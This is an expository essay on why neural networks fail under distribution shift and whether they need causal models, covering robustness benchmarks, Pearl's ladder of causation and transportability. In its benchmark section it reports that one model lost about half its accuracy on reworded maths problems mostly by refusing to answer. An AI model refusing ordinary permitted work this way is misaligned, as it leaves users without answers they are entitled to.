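Training on adversarial examples makes networks harder to fool, but they still make many errors under attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs on which accuracy without an attack is well above 90%. They projected that accuracy under attack would level off at about 90% even with larger networks and more data.

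It is unclear whether adversarial failures have anything to do with causes. The attacker computes the alteration from the network's weights, so a causal graph could include an arrow from the network to the picture, but that arrow would not explain why the network is so sensitive to the alteration. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave evidence for a link in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They altered pictures until a network misread them, labelled each picture with the network's wrong answer, and trained a new network on the result. The new network did well above chance on ordinary photographs, so the alterations must contain faint patterns that predict the class. These patterns resemble shortcuts, although their link to the class does not reverse in ordinary photographs.

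### New combinations of familiar parts

Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested networks on a toy language called SCAN, in which a command such as "jump twice" stands for a sequence of actions. When they split the commands at random into training and test sets, the best network translated more than 99% of the test commands correctly. They then trained networks only on commands that needed up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that needed 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% right. Both sets of commands used the same words and rules, but the networks had not learned the rules in a form that worked for longer action sequences.

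Language models later solved this test with some help. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) had an OpenAI model break each command into parts and translate them in order. With 14 worked examples, it got at least 99% of the commands right, including the longer ones, compared with 16% when they asked it simply to reason step by step. The researchers had shown the model how to divide the problem, so part of the success was due to them. After the long original proofs of 2026, recombination no longer looks like a general barrier.

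The SCAN benchmark has no confounder and no shortcut whose link to the correct answer reverses in testing. Each command calls for the same actions in training and in testing, so the change is a covariate shift. Reweighting the training examples cannot correct it because none of them is long enough. Other failures of recombination do have a causal description. A network that has seen almost only red squares and blue hearts, for example, may call a blue square a heart because it has learned to use colour as a shortcut.

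### Reworded and rearranged problems

For language models, the mildest test is to change the names or numbers in a problem. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) applies this test to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, using 1,000 school arithmetic problems. When the model wrote out its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points, and 1.8% of the problems went from correct to incorrect after the change. Larger changes can reduce accuracy more. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues in which accuracy fell by up to 51.55% as the changes to the numbers increased.

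In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) altered competition maths problems so that the original solution method no longer worked. Models trained to reason at length also lost accuracy, about 16 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-mini and 13 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Some models applied the old method anyway, as if they had memorised it. But the altered problems were also harder, so the drop reflects both brittleness and the added difficulty.

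*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) altered the text of problems from the AIME, an American high school mathematics competition, without changing the mathematics. It used 13 kinds of alteration, such as reversing the words or mixing in a second problem. When the altered text needed decoding, the prompt gave the rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B, two smaller models that anyone can download. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer, perhaps because it mistook the scrambled text for an attack.

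The layout affected even strong models. Gemini got 99% of the 2024 problems right when the text ran back and forth across a grid, but only 65% when the same text ran up and down the columns. Language models receive text in chunks of several letters, which vertical writing breaks up. Golikov and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if the model ran out of space, so some of the weaker models may have used up their space decoding the text.

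Another test is to insert a mistake into the model's own reasoning and let it continue. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT 5.2 lost 7% of its accuracy after an arithmetic error, while three small models lost 35% to 58%. On all these kinds of test, the strongest models of 2026 are far more stable than small ones. But average scores can hide unstable answers. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) therefore looks only at problems that a model always solves in their original form, and calls a success "spurious" if some rewrite of the problem lowers the model's accuracy by at least 25 points.

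A causal graph can describe some of these failures. In a word problem about a child buying apples, the child's name does not affect the number of apples, so an answer that changes with the name depends on something irrelevant. The model may, for instance, be recalling a published problem. Failures on vertical text do not fit this description, because the model has to read every letter and there is no irrelevant cue to ignore.

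### Accuracy in familiar and new domains

Although models can fail in many ways, a model's accuracy in one domain often predicts its accuracy in another. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large networks, and plotted each model's accuracy in the familiar domain against its accuracy in a new one. The points usually fell close to a straight line. Accuracy was often lower in the new domain, but the models ranked in roughly the same order.

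The line is straightest when both accuracies are put on the scale of a bell curve. The function Φ⁻¹ does this. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. In the simplest case, the relation is

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy)

If a is 0.7, a model with 80% accuracy in its original domain will have about 72% in the new one, and a model with 95% will have about 87.5%. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected version of that dataset, a straight line explained 99.5% of the variation in accuracy on the new version. For satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4%. For wildlife camera images, it explained 88.1% among models first trained on other photographs and 53.6% among the rest.

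Miller and colleagues proved that such a line appears in a simplified setting where two classes form round clouds of points in d-dimensional space. Moving to the new domain multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α and the clouds' spread by γ, and shifts the centres in a random direction. The slope a is then α/γ. When d is large, the random shift barely disturbs the line, because a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction any given model relies on.

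This also suggests that the line should fail when an attacker chooses the direction after seeing the models, because the proof no longer applies. A reversed shortcut is similar, since it changes what some models rely on. In the invented hospitals, for example, the rule that used the marker did better than the other rule at first but worse after the reversal.

Accuracy under familiar conditions does not always predict accuracy under new ones. Miller and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals, then tested them at another hospital that prepared and stained its slides differently. Among networks with 95% accuracy on slides from the original hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Certain kinds of noise also weakened the relationship. When noise affected all pixels independently, a straight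 line relating accuracy on the original and noisy pictures explained only 44% of the variation, but this rose to 93% when the noise varied in the same way as the pictures themselves.

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) reversed the relation between accuracy in the training domain and accuracy in a new one by adding wrong labels to the training data. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour partly predicted the label, and trained networks until they fitted every example, including the mislabelled ones. In the new domain, the digits were correctly labelled and colour predicted the label less well. The two accuracies rose together when few training labels were wrong, but one rose as the other fell when many were. To memorise a wrong label, a network has to use incidental details of the picture, and these details change in a new domain. The relation also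 reversed for satellite pictures, but only when the networks had memorised wrong labels; weakening the shortcut alone did not reverse it.

A strong overall correlation between networks' accuracy on familiar and new data can hide a large group of cases where the relationship reverses. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 networks on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on 71,433 films from a fifth. The correlation between accuracy on the original collections and accuracy on the fifth was 0.86, on a scale from −1 to 1. But on 55,000 of the new films, it was −0.60. Networks that were better on average did worse on patients with conditions of the lining around the lungs. Accuracy on the remaining films must have risen steeply enough to outweigh this decline.

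Salaudeen and colleagues had searched for X-rays that would give a negative correlation, so finding some is less surprising than it sounds. The result is more convincing because it also held for networks that played no part in the search, and because random selections of X-rays kept a strong positive correlation. The exception covered three quarters of the X-rays but only 6% of a set of sketches. Correlations also don't measure how much accuracy the better networks lost.

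*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the line shouldn't reassure anyone who worries about shortcuts, because most of the popular benchmarks contain no change that would make a shortcut harmful. Even with such a change, if every network in a comparison relied on the same shortcut to the same degree, all of them would lose accuracy and the points could still form a perfect line.

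### Larger and more varied training data

More data of the same kind makes networks more accurate without making them less sensitive to change. Miller and colleagues trained models on between 1% and 80% of CIFAR-10, and the models stayed on the same line relating accuracy on the original data to accuracy on shifted data. Extra data can even do harm if some of it is mislabelled. In a simplified linear setting, Sanyal and colleagues found that enlarging such a training set raised accuracy on similar data but lowered it on shifted data.

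Varied training data helps more. One way to provide it is pretraining, which means training a network on a large general collection before training it on the task at hand. Jeon and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, raised the accuracy of ResNet18, a standard small network, from 62% to 82% on five datasets in which they controlled the changes. On three real collections, of wildlife, satellite and tissue pictures, accuracy rose from 54% to 62%. But Miller and colleagues found that pretraining altered the usual relation between accuracy in familiar and in changed conditions only for some tasks. The relation changed for wildlife camera pictures, possibly because everyday photographs show animals from many angles, but not for satellite pictures, which are always taken from directly above.

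Jeon and colleagues tested seven general models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, that were trained on material from the web and need no further training on a task. The models averaged 82.3% on the controlled datasets and 32.2% on the real ones. GPT-4o scored 58% on the tissue slides, where guessing would score 50%. The low scores there also reflect a weakness with tissue slides from any hospital.

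A model trained on much of the web has probably already seen sketches, cartoons and foggy photographs, so a benchmark that treats them as new domains may not test how the model handles anything new. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) warn of this contamination in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, and *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests it as one reason for the high scores of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. It hardly matters to a user whether a model copes with fog because it generalises well or because it has seen fog before, but the difference matters for predicting how the model will perform in conditions that the web does not cover, such as images from a scanner introduced next year.

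### Several changes at once

In practice, several conditions usually change at once. A new hospital may have different patients, a different scanner and different markers. Jeon and colleagues combined changes deliberately, using pictures whose features they could control. In one dataset, the task was to name a shape. They could make colour a shortcut by training almost entirely on red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts, and could also make one colour rare or leave it out of training. The test pictures contained every combination of shape and colour equally often.

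In more than 100,000 training runs, several changes together usually did more damage than one. The exception was the colour shortcut, which did more damage than the other two changes combined. Adding either of them to it made almost no difference, presumably because a network that identifies colour instead of shape already makes so many errors that changing the background adds few more.

Methods designed for one kind of change also tended to help with the others. This fits the finding by Miller's group that better models are better nearly everywhere, and makes it hard to infer the cause of a failure from the method that reduces it. Without pretraining, augmentation helped only on the controlled datasets, where it raised accuracy from 62% to about 70%. On the real collections, the augmented networks scored between 49% and 52%, no better than the plain network's 54%.

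### Which failures are about causes

*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) documents that machine learning researchers often call a correlation spurious simply because it fails to hold in new data. If that were enough to make a failure causal, almost every failure under changed conditions would count as causal, and Pearl's side would be right by definition. A more informative test is whether a causal graph drawn beforehand would have identified a cue that the network should not have relied on.

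Hospital markers in medical images are shortcuts that fit a causal explanation. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) describes medical shortcuts as correlations that confounders create. The scenery behind an animal, the colour of a shape and the name in an arithmetic problem also fit this description. In Jeon's experiments, failures of this kind were the most damaging, which gives the causal view some support. However, those experiments made the shortcut almost perfectly reliable in training, and few real cues are that reliable.

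When networks failed on noise, blur, long SCAN commands and vertical text, they were using the right information rather than a shortcut, but could not process it in an unfamiliar form. Knowing that the animal causes the picture, and not the other way round, would not help a network recognise the animal in the dark. Whether adversarial examples belong with these failures or with shortcut learning depends on whether the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found count as shortcuts. The missed oedema at Stanford could also belong to either group, and finding out would take an experiment that varied the patients, the beam direction and the labels separately.

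## The view that causal models are what networks lack

A network that relies on a hospital's marker, or on the scenery behind an animal, seems to have missed something about causes. Pearl thinks brittleness is inevitable in any system that learns only which things occur together, however much data it has. In 2018, Pearl and Mackenzie expected that combining data with causal reasoning would lead to systems that could plan actions they had never seen and explain themselves in terms of cause and effect.

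### From watching to acting

Pearl's argument starts with where the data come from, which he and Mackenzie illustrate with an execution. A court gives the order, a captain passes it on, and two soldiers, A and B, fire. Both are perfect shots who fire only on command, and either shot is enough to kill. A reporter who attends many such scenes will only ever record that all of these events happened, from the court's order to the prisoner's death, or that none of them did.

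These records can answer questions about what an observer would see. If A fired, for example, then B fired too. But they cannot show what would happen if A decided to fire without waiting for the command, because A never fired alone. Anyone who knows the story can see that the prisoner would die and that B probably would not fire. The records would look the same if A's rifle held blanks and only B's shots were lethal, in which case the prisoner would survive A's shot. Recording another thousand executions would not help the reporter choose between the two stories.

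To answer a question about acting, we therefore need either an experiment or a causal model. With a model, we delete the arrow from the captain to A, as we did with the arrow to the hospital marker, and work out what follows.

Pearl then connects acting with brittleness. When conditions change, something has overridden one of the system's usual rules, much as soldier A did, and a network trained under the old rules has no examples of the new ones. Associations alone also do not reveal which rule has changed. Suppose 10% of the patients at hospital A have pneumonia and 26% of its films show a shadow, and this second share then rises to 44%. Pneumonia may have become more common and now affect 40% of the patients, or the hospital may have bought a scanner that shows shadows in 40% of healthy patients instead of 20%. Both explanations fit the number of shadows, but a patient with a shadow has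 a 73% chance of having pneumonia under the first and only an 18% chance under the second.

This part of the argument is limited because Pearl's reporter watches a system whose rules never change. Records from several hospitals, or from before and after a change, contain more information. Pearl himself showed, with Jin Tian, that sudden local changes can reveal the direction of some causal arrows.

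### The mini Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing whether a computer could pass for a person in a typed conversation. In Pearl and Mackenzie's "mini Turing test", someone gives the machine a simple story in whatever format suits it, then asks causal questions that a person could answer. The test is "mini" because it covers only causal reasoning and the machine does not have to learn the story for itself.

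The firing squad example illustrates each level of Pearl's ladder with a question. The first is whether the court gave the order if the prisoner is dead, and the answer is yes. The second is whether B fires if A fires on his own initiative, and he probably does not. The third is whether the dead prisoner would have lived if A had refused to shoot. He would not have, because B's shot would have killed him anyway.

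In another example, which uses numbers, 99% of a million children receive a smallpox vaccine. One vaccinated child in 100 has a reaction, and one reaction in 100 is fatal. Among the unvaccinated, one child in 50 catches smallpox, and one in five of those dies. The vaccine therefore kills 99 children and smallpox kills 40. If we set the vaccination rate to zero in the model and leave everything else alone, smallpox kills 4,000, so a ban on the vaccine would increase deaths even though the original death counts seem to support one.

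Pearl and Mackenzie argue that a machine could not cheat by storing a list of questions and answers, because the list would be too long. For ten variables that each take two values, they estimate about 30 million possible questions, because each variable can be left out of a question, observed at either value, or set to either value. A causal model is far smaller. If each of the ten variables has at most two direct causes, 40 probabilities are enough to answer all the questions about seeing and doing, provided there are no hidden confounders. Pearl told causaLens, a company that sells causal software, that causal models are "a parsimonious representation of a world model".

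The counting argument shows that a machine that passes must have some compact way of working out the answers, but not that this must be a causal graph. Pearl and Mackenzie also present the argument as a reply to Searle's Chinese room, but it is only a partial one. The person in Searle's room follows a rule book, which could contain a compact causal model, and Searle would still say that the person understood nothing.

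### Why Pearl wants the knowledge written down

Pearl and Mackenzie deliberately leave the hardest part, how a machine acquires the story, out of the mini Turing test. They think researchers should decide how to represent causal knowledge before deciding how a machine should acquire it, because a machine can't store what it learns without a suitable format.

Many machine learning researchers would rather let the format emerge from the data. Pearl (2020), in *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, accepts that evolution may have produced human intelligence this way but considers it a bad research strategy, because it is slow and people often have to act on sparse data. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the data were unreliable and came from many sources, so people had to interpret them using existing models of how epidemics spread.

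Pearl also argues that the format determines which questions people can use the knowledge to answer. Storing knowledge is meant to avoid repeating the work of discovery for every new question, but a store of conditional probabilities is no use for predicting the effect of a policy. He adds that people will use the answers to make decisions or assign blame, and that they think about both in terms of causes. This last reason supports systems that can give causal explanations, but it has less bearing on whether those systems will work in a new hospital, since a reliable network might be unable to explain anything.

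### Changing one mechanism at a time

Pearl came to causality partly through expert systems, programs that stored specialists' knowledge. In The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*, an interview, he recalls wondering why people building these systems always drew arrows from causes to effects. Car repair suggested an answer. When a manufacturer moves a part in a new car model, a system for diagnosing faults needs only one change if its knowledge runs from causes to effects, but the change affects much more of the system if its knowledge runs from effects to causes.

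Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues turned this idea into a general principle in *Toward Causal Representation Learning* (2021). Take variables x₁ to xₙ and write PAᵢ for the direct causes of xᵢ. If the model leaves out no confounder, the joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of values, is a product with one term for each variable:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | PA₁) · P(x₂ | PA₂) · … · P(xₙ | PAₙ)

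Each term describes a mechanism, the process that produces one variable from its causes. According to the principle of independent mechanisms, knowing one term doesn't help us infer another, and changing one doesn't change another. For instance, we can't infer how common pneumonia is from how it looks on an X-ray. Schölkopf and colleagues also hypothesize that a change in the world usually alters only a few terms.

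The laws of probability also let us write the same distribution in the opposite order, starting with the shadow. The table shows what happens to both versions when the pneumonia rate at hospital A falls from 40% to 10%.

| Order | Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause to effect | Pneumonia | 40% | 10% |
| Cause to effect | Shadow, if pneumonia | 80% | 80% |
| Cause to effect | Shadow, if no pneumonia | 20% | 20% |
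| Effect to cause | Shadow | 44% | 26% |
| Effect to cause | Pneumonia, if shadow | 73% | 31% |
| Effect to cause | Pneumonia, if no shadow | 14% | 3% |

In the causal order, only the disease rate changes, and the hospital can find the new rate without diagnosing anyone. If 80% of the ill and 20% of the rest have a shadow, and 26% of films show one, then 10% of the patients are ill and the chance of pneumonia given a shadow is 31%. A network that has learned only the chance of pneumonia given a film would need newly labelled films. The causal method works only if someone knows that the disease rate changed and the scanner did not, which Pearl says cannot be learned from associations.

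The principle describes a tendency, and other orders can be just as stable by coincidence. In the pooled data from the two hospitals, the reversal changed neither the share of films with a shadow nor the chance of pneumonia given a shadow, because the rise at one hospital cancelled the fall at the other. A move to a new hospital can also change many mechanisms at once.

### Predicting a drug's effect in another city

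The clearest practical benefit of causal knowledge is that it sometimes lets people predict the effect of an action in a place where nobody has tried it. Elias Bareinboim and Pearl call this transportability. Suppose a drug cures 80% of young patients and 40% of old ones. In the city that ran the trial, 75% of patients are young, so 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70% recover. Another city wants to use the drug, but only 25% of its patients are young.

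Write P for probabilities in the trial city and P\* for those in the new city. Let x stand for taking the drug, y for recovery and z for age group. The transport formula is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z)

It weights the trial's recovery rate for each age group by that group's share of the new city's patients, which gives 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%. This requires only the patients' ages from the city, not data on how any of them responded to the drug.

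Two steps in the derivation require causal assumptions. By the rules of probability, the recovery rate in the new city is the sum over age groups of P\*(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z | do(x)). We can replace P\*(z | do(x)) with P\*(z) because taking a drug does not change anyone's age. The same step would be wrong if z were blood pressure measured after treatment. We can replace P\*(y | do(x), z) with the trial's figure only if no other difference between the cities affects recovery among patients of the same age who take the drug. If the old people in the new city are frailer and only 20% of them recover, the true figure is 35%, and we could not tell this from the city's records of age. The trial must also have assigned the drug at random and included enough patients of each age.

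Choosing z requires causal knowledge too. Suppose the records give hair colour instead of age. In the trial city, all the old patients have grey hair and none of the young ones do. In the new city, 75% of patients have grey hair. Using hair colour as z gives 50% again, which is correct if the new city's patients are older. But if they are the same ages as those in the trial city, and two thirds of the young ones dye their hair grey, the drug would cure 70% of them. The records of hair colour are the same in both cases, so finding the right answer requires knowing why the cities differ.

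A neural network trained on the trial's results, with age as an input, would learn the two recovery rates, and averaging its predictions over the new city's patients would also give 50%. The causal model adds reasons to trust the calculation. Researchers can draw a graph, mark every mechanism that may differ between the cities, and use an algorithm that either finds a valid formula or reports that none exists. They still have to supply the graph, and data alone often cannot determine it.

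Some supporters think that coping with change requires causal knowledge. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) presents this as a theorem. It assumes that one structural causal model underlies all the domains, and that the inputs divide into causal features and spurious ones, whose relation to the answer varies from domain to domain. A predictor that uses only causal features then has the lowest achievable error in every domain, while one that uses a spurious feature does worse in at least one domain.

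Much of this conclusion follows from how Fokoué sets up the problem. He assumes that the mechanism that produces the answer never changes, but in the invented hospitals the mechanism for pneumonia does change. His proof also treats any feature with an invariant relation to the answer as a cause, though an effect can have such a relation too. If all the hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, a shadow caused by the disease would predict it equally well in each. A separate theorem about agents that cope with many changes better supports the claim that causal models are necessary, but it also suggests that capable systems can learn these models without anyone building them in.

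### What Pearl now says about language models

In 2018, Pearl and Mackenzie predicted that deep learning systems would never answer questions about interventions as long as they used only passively collected data and had no causal model. In November 2026, Afifi-Sabet, in *QOTD*, repeated their summary of the field, that deep learning has produced machines with "truly impressive abilities but no intelligence".

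Language models were hard to reconcile with the prediction because they answered causal questions even though nobody had given them a causal model. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), an interview with his co-author, Pearl described asking ChatGPT what would have happened if one of the two riflemen had not fired. It first responded that shooting people is dangerous. After more prompting, it gave what Pearl called an "A+ answer", that the other soldier's shot would have killed the prisoner anyway.

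Pearl said he had to reconsider his proof that observational data cannot answer causal questions, because he had overlooked that text could contain causal information. He told Mackenzie that the ladder's restrictions "do not hold anymore" for systems trained on text. This is a concession, because it means a network can answer questions about acting and imagining after only ordinary training.

The mathematics behind the ladder still holds, however. It concerns data collected by observing a system, such as a record of which patients smoked and which developed cancer. The sentence "smoking causes cancer" is a conclusion someone drew from such data using experiments and assumptions. In the more recent interview with The Peterman Post, Pearl likewise says that language models do not violate the ladder, because doctors and other authors have already interpreted the data the models are trained on.

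Wu and Yu's *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation* concludes that language models have refuted Pearl's criticism of AI, but that giving machines an engine for causal inference is still a good idea. Fokoué concedes less than Pearl does. He still places language models on the lowest level of the ladder and attributes any apparent causal reasoning to regularities in their training data.

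In 2023, Pearl still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model of its own. He predicted that it would need to be prompted from scratch for a problem with the same causal structure but a different subject, such as inoculation, though he did not report having tried this. Researchers can test the prediction by changing a problem's subject while keeping its causal structure.

By 2026 Pearl's main objection was that language models summarise world models written by people instead of discovering them from data. He says this in StationLM's *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026), a transcript of a January podcast with Sam Harris, and adds that some mathematical limits are "not crossable by scaling up". Harris asked whether engineers could feed in the hospitals' data as well, and Pearl replied that causation does not follow from correlation.

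Pearl used to say that faking causal reasoning amounts to having it, because faking it is so hard. He now says that language models get around this difficulty by taking the answers from the internet. In The Peterman Post, he proposes a test in which a system is given raw data on patients, smoking and cancer, and allowed to run some experiments, to see what it can discover without access to articles. He doubts that language models could pass.

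This would be a good test of whether a system can discover causes, but it is stricter than the standard we apply to human scientists, who depend heavily on what others have written. Pearl answers that babies learn a great deal from the toys in their cribs without reading anything. He still sees a use for language models in general intelligence. He would use them to estimate probabilities from limited samples and add separate methods for reasoning about interventions and counterfactuals.

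### Machines that run their own experiments

Pearl's argument is about learning by watching. In an August 2020 email exchange published with *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio replied that a machine could also act. Babies learn about cause and effect before they can read, and chimpanzees learn about it without ever reading. Bengio argued that a robot might do the same from richer data that include the results of its own and others' interventions.

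Pearl answered that the same experience would teach a baby more than a chimpanzee, because the baby is born with a richer template for organising it. He thinks structural causal models provide such a template, with blanks that experience can fill. Bengio agreed and said he would call the template an inductive bias, the machine-learning term for whatever leads a system to prefer some explanations over others. They seem to have been closer than their starting points suggest, since both thought the machine needed some structure to learn efficiently and neither thought a person had to write every causal fact into it. They did not settle whether that structure has to be an explicit causal model.

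The clearest examples of machines that act are systems trained by reinforcement learning, which try actions and learn from the rewards. In 2023, Pearl placed them at "level one and three-fourths". A chess program can learn from many games that one move leads to checkmate more often than another, but he said it could not infer anything about a third move it had never tried. This is true of a program that only records its results. Many chess programs can use the rules to work out where an untried move leads, but the rules serve as their causal model, which supports Pearl's point.

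He added that such systems cannot work out what would happen if they combined two actions. Suppose two drugs each raise the recovery rate from 40% to 60% when taken alone. Patients who take both might recover 80% of the time, or 60% if the drugs work in the same way, or less if they interfere with each other. Trials of each drug alone cannot show which will happen, so someone has to test the combination or know something about how the drugs work.

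When The Peterman Post's interviewer asked whether a fleet of experimenting robots that shared their data could fill some of the gap, Pearl said "Sure", but pointed out that monkeys also act on the world and never discovered Maxwell's equations. He suspects people have an inborn curiosity about how to control their surroundings, but he is not certain that this would be enough.

Experiments with language models now provide some evidence. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Precup, 2026) compares the models with adults on a version of the "blicket detector" task, in which players run tests to find out which objects produce an effect. Sometimes one object is enough, and sometimes several must be present together. Adults usually find the second kind of rule hard, but they did much better when they could choose their own tests. Some of the best language models came close to human accuracy,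 though they often explored less efficiently. These models had already learned from human writing, so they do not meet Pearl's condition of working without it. But they had to discover the rule in each game by acting, and no one had given them its causal graph.

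## The view that capable systems learn causal models for themselves

On one view, a system that gets enough evidence about causes, and has to cope with enough changes, will acquire causal knowledge that nobody built in. If so, it is unsurprising that the language models in Precup's experiment could discover causal rules.

### Causal evidence in text and in action

Text is one source of such evidence, as Pearl now accepts. Language models train on clinical trial reports, repair manuals and arguments about who caused an accident, and can pick up the writers' causal conclusions along with their mistakes.

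A system can also get causal evidence by acting. In Pearl and Mackenzie's drugstore example, a program could set the toothpaste price at random for a few months, regardless of what competitors did. This would create the cases that the records lacked, and the resulting sales would be evidence about do(price).

In an early demonstration, *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues used rewards to train a network with memory. In each round, the network faced a new small system of linked variables. It had a few steps to gather information, in some versions by setting variables itself, and then had to pick the variable that would have the highest value after an outside intervention. Networks that saw the results of interventions earned more reward than those that only watched, and the strategy worked on systems withheld from training.

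The researchers gave these networks a long series of causal puzzles but no causal graph. A program can easily run millions of experiments in a simulated world, but a hospital cannot give patients pneumonia at random to see how their X-rays change.

### Causal questions in ordinary probability

Pearl has long held that causal questions need vocabulary that statistics lacks, such as the do-operator. In *Position*, Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025) argue that ordinary probability is enough to answer them, provided the model describes the changed situation as well as the observed one.

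Their example is a survey about aspirin. People with worse headaches take more aspirin, and worse headaches also last longer. With the settings that Mlodozeniec and colleagues use for illustration, people who take twice the dose have headaches about one and a half times as long, yet assigning someone twice the dose would halve the headache. Write z for the severity of the headache, t for the dose and y for how long it lasts. Someone who merely looks up the people who took dose t gets

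p(y | t) = Σ_z p(y | t, z) · p(z | t)

To answer the causal question, we describe a second population in which an experimenter sets the dose. We assume that the severities are as common as before, that the dose no longer depends on severity, and that a given dose affects a given headache in the same way. Ordinary probability then gives

Σ_z p(y | t, z) · p(z)

The only difference is that p(z) has replaced p(z | t). Pearl's method gives the same answer for do(t), but this derivation never uses the do-operator, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues regard as a useful shorthand for describing the second population.

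They also think that spelling everything out in a probability model is more flexible. Suppose a friend's headache lasted all morning, and we ask whether a stronger tablet would have cured it. The headache should be just as severe in the imagined case. But tablets vary slightly in how much of the drug they contain, and there is little reason to assume that a different tablet would have deviated by the same amount. Pearl's standard definition of a counterfactual keeps all such random variation the same, whereas a probability model lets us choose which variation to keep.

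Pearl would probably reply that the assumptions contain the causal knowledge. The survey does not show that severity affects the dose rather than the reverse, or that the effect of a dose would stay the same if someone else chose it. In his later work, he calls a concept causal if it cannot be defined from the distribution of the observed variables, and by that standard these assumptions are causal in any notation. He and Alexander Balke had themselves proposed a model with two linked worlds in 1994.

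Mlodozeniec and colleagues agree that the assumptions are indispensable and consider the disagreement mostly semantic, which seems right. Their argument removes one reason for thinking that a network needs special causal machinery, but it does not explain how a network would acquire the assumptions.

### A theorem about robust agents

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that, under certain assumptions, an agent that copes with a sufficiently large set of changes must have learned a causal model. Pearl and Bareinboim's work on transportability does not rule out coping with changing conditions without causal knowledge, because it considers only knowledge that a causal graph can express. Neural networks have other inductive biases that might have been good enough in practice, but the theorem shows that, under its assumptions, they are not enough by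 themselves.

An agent here is any system that chooses actions to achieve a goal. It receives some information about its surroundings, makes a decision D, and gets a score U, called its utility, which depends on the decision and on the state of the world. Its policy is the rule that turns information into decisions. A pneumonia classifier fits this description, with the diagnosis as its decision and a higher score for a correct one. The agent's regret, δ, is how far its average score falls short of the best possible:

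δ = (average U under the best policy) − (average U under the agent's policy)

Richens and Everitt call these changes local interventions. Each one replaces a variable's values according to a fixed rule that ignores all other variables. The rule might set every patient's marker to A, swap A and B, or add 10 to every brightness value. Changes can also be blended, so that chance decides which of several applies to each case. Hiding some of the agent's information counts as a change too.

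If the agent has zero regret under every change in this family, its decisions are enough to recover the causal graph over every variable that influences the score, along with all the graph's probabilities. If the regret is small, the recovered probabilities have errors roughly proportional to it. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that anyone with an accurate causal model can work out a low-regret policy for each change.

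### Finding causes from switching points

The proof recovers probabilities from the points where the agent's best decision switches. For example, a program might have to call each patient at the two invented hospitals ill or healthy, scoring 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. To keep the arithmetic short, we hide the films and tell the program only what has changed.

Suppose all patients now come from hospital A's population, in which 60% are healthy. The best answer is "healthy". Next we blend this change with another that makes everyone ill. For each patient, the first change applies with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. If p is the share of healthy people under the first change, the average scores are:

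- always answering "healthy": qp
- always answering "ill": q(1 − p) + (1 − q) = 1 − qp

The two are equal when q = 1/(2p), which is 0.83 for hospital A. The program should answer "healthy" when q is above that value and "ill" when it is below. An observer who does not know p can try many values of q, find where the program's answer switches, and calculate p from that value.

For hospital B, where 90% are healthy, the switch comes at 0.56. Since the two switching points differ, the hospital must affect who is ill. With no change to the hospitals, the switch comes at 0.67, from which the observer can infer that 75% of patients are healthy overall. Since 60% are healthy at one hospital and 90% at the other, half the patients must come from each. The full proof continues in this way, from the causes of the score to the causes of those causes. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents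 learn causal world model* gives the same intuition, that an agent has to take account of everything that affects its score to keep control of that score through every disturbance.

The method can also distinguish between two explanations that fit the X-ray films equally well. In one, the markers are harmless. In the other, hospital A's marker is a token that inflames the lungs, and the hospitals are otherwise alike.

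| Change that we tell the program about | Switching point if markers are harmless | Switching point if token A inflames the lungs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at hospital A, with marker A | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Everyone at hospital B, with marker B | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Everyone at hospital B, with marker A | 0.56 | 0.83 |

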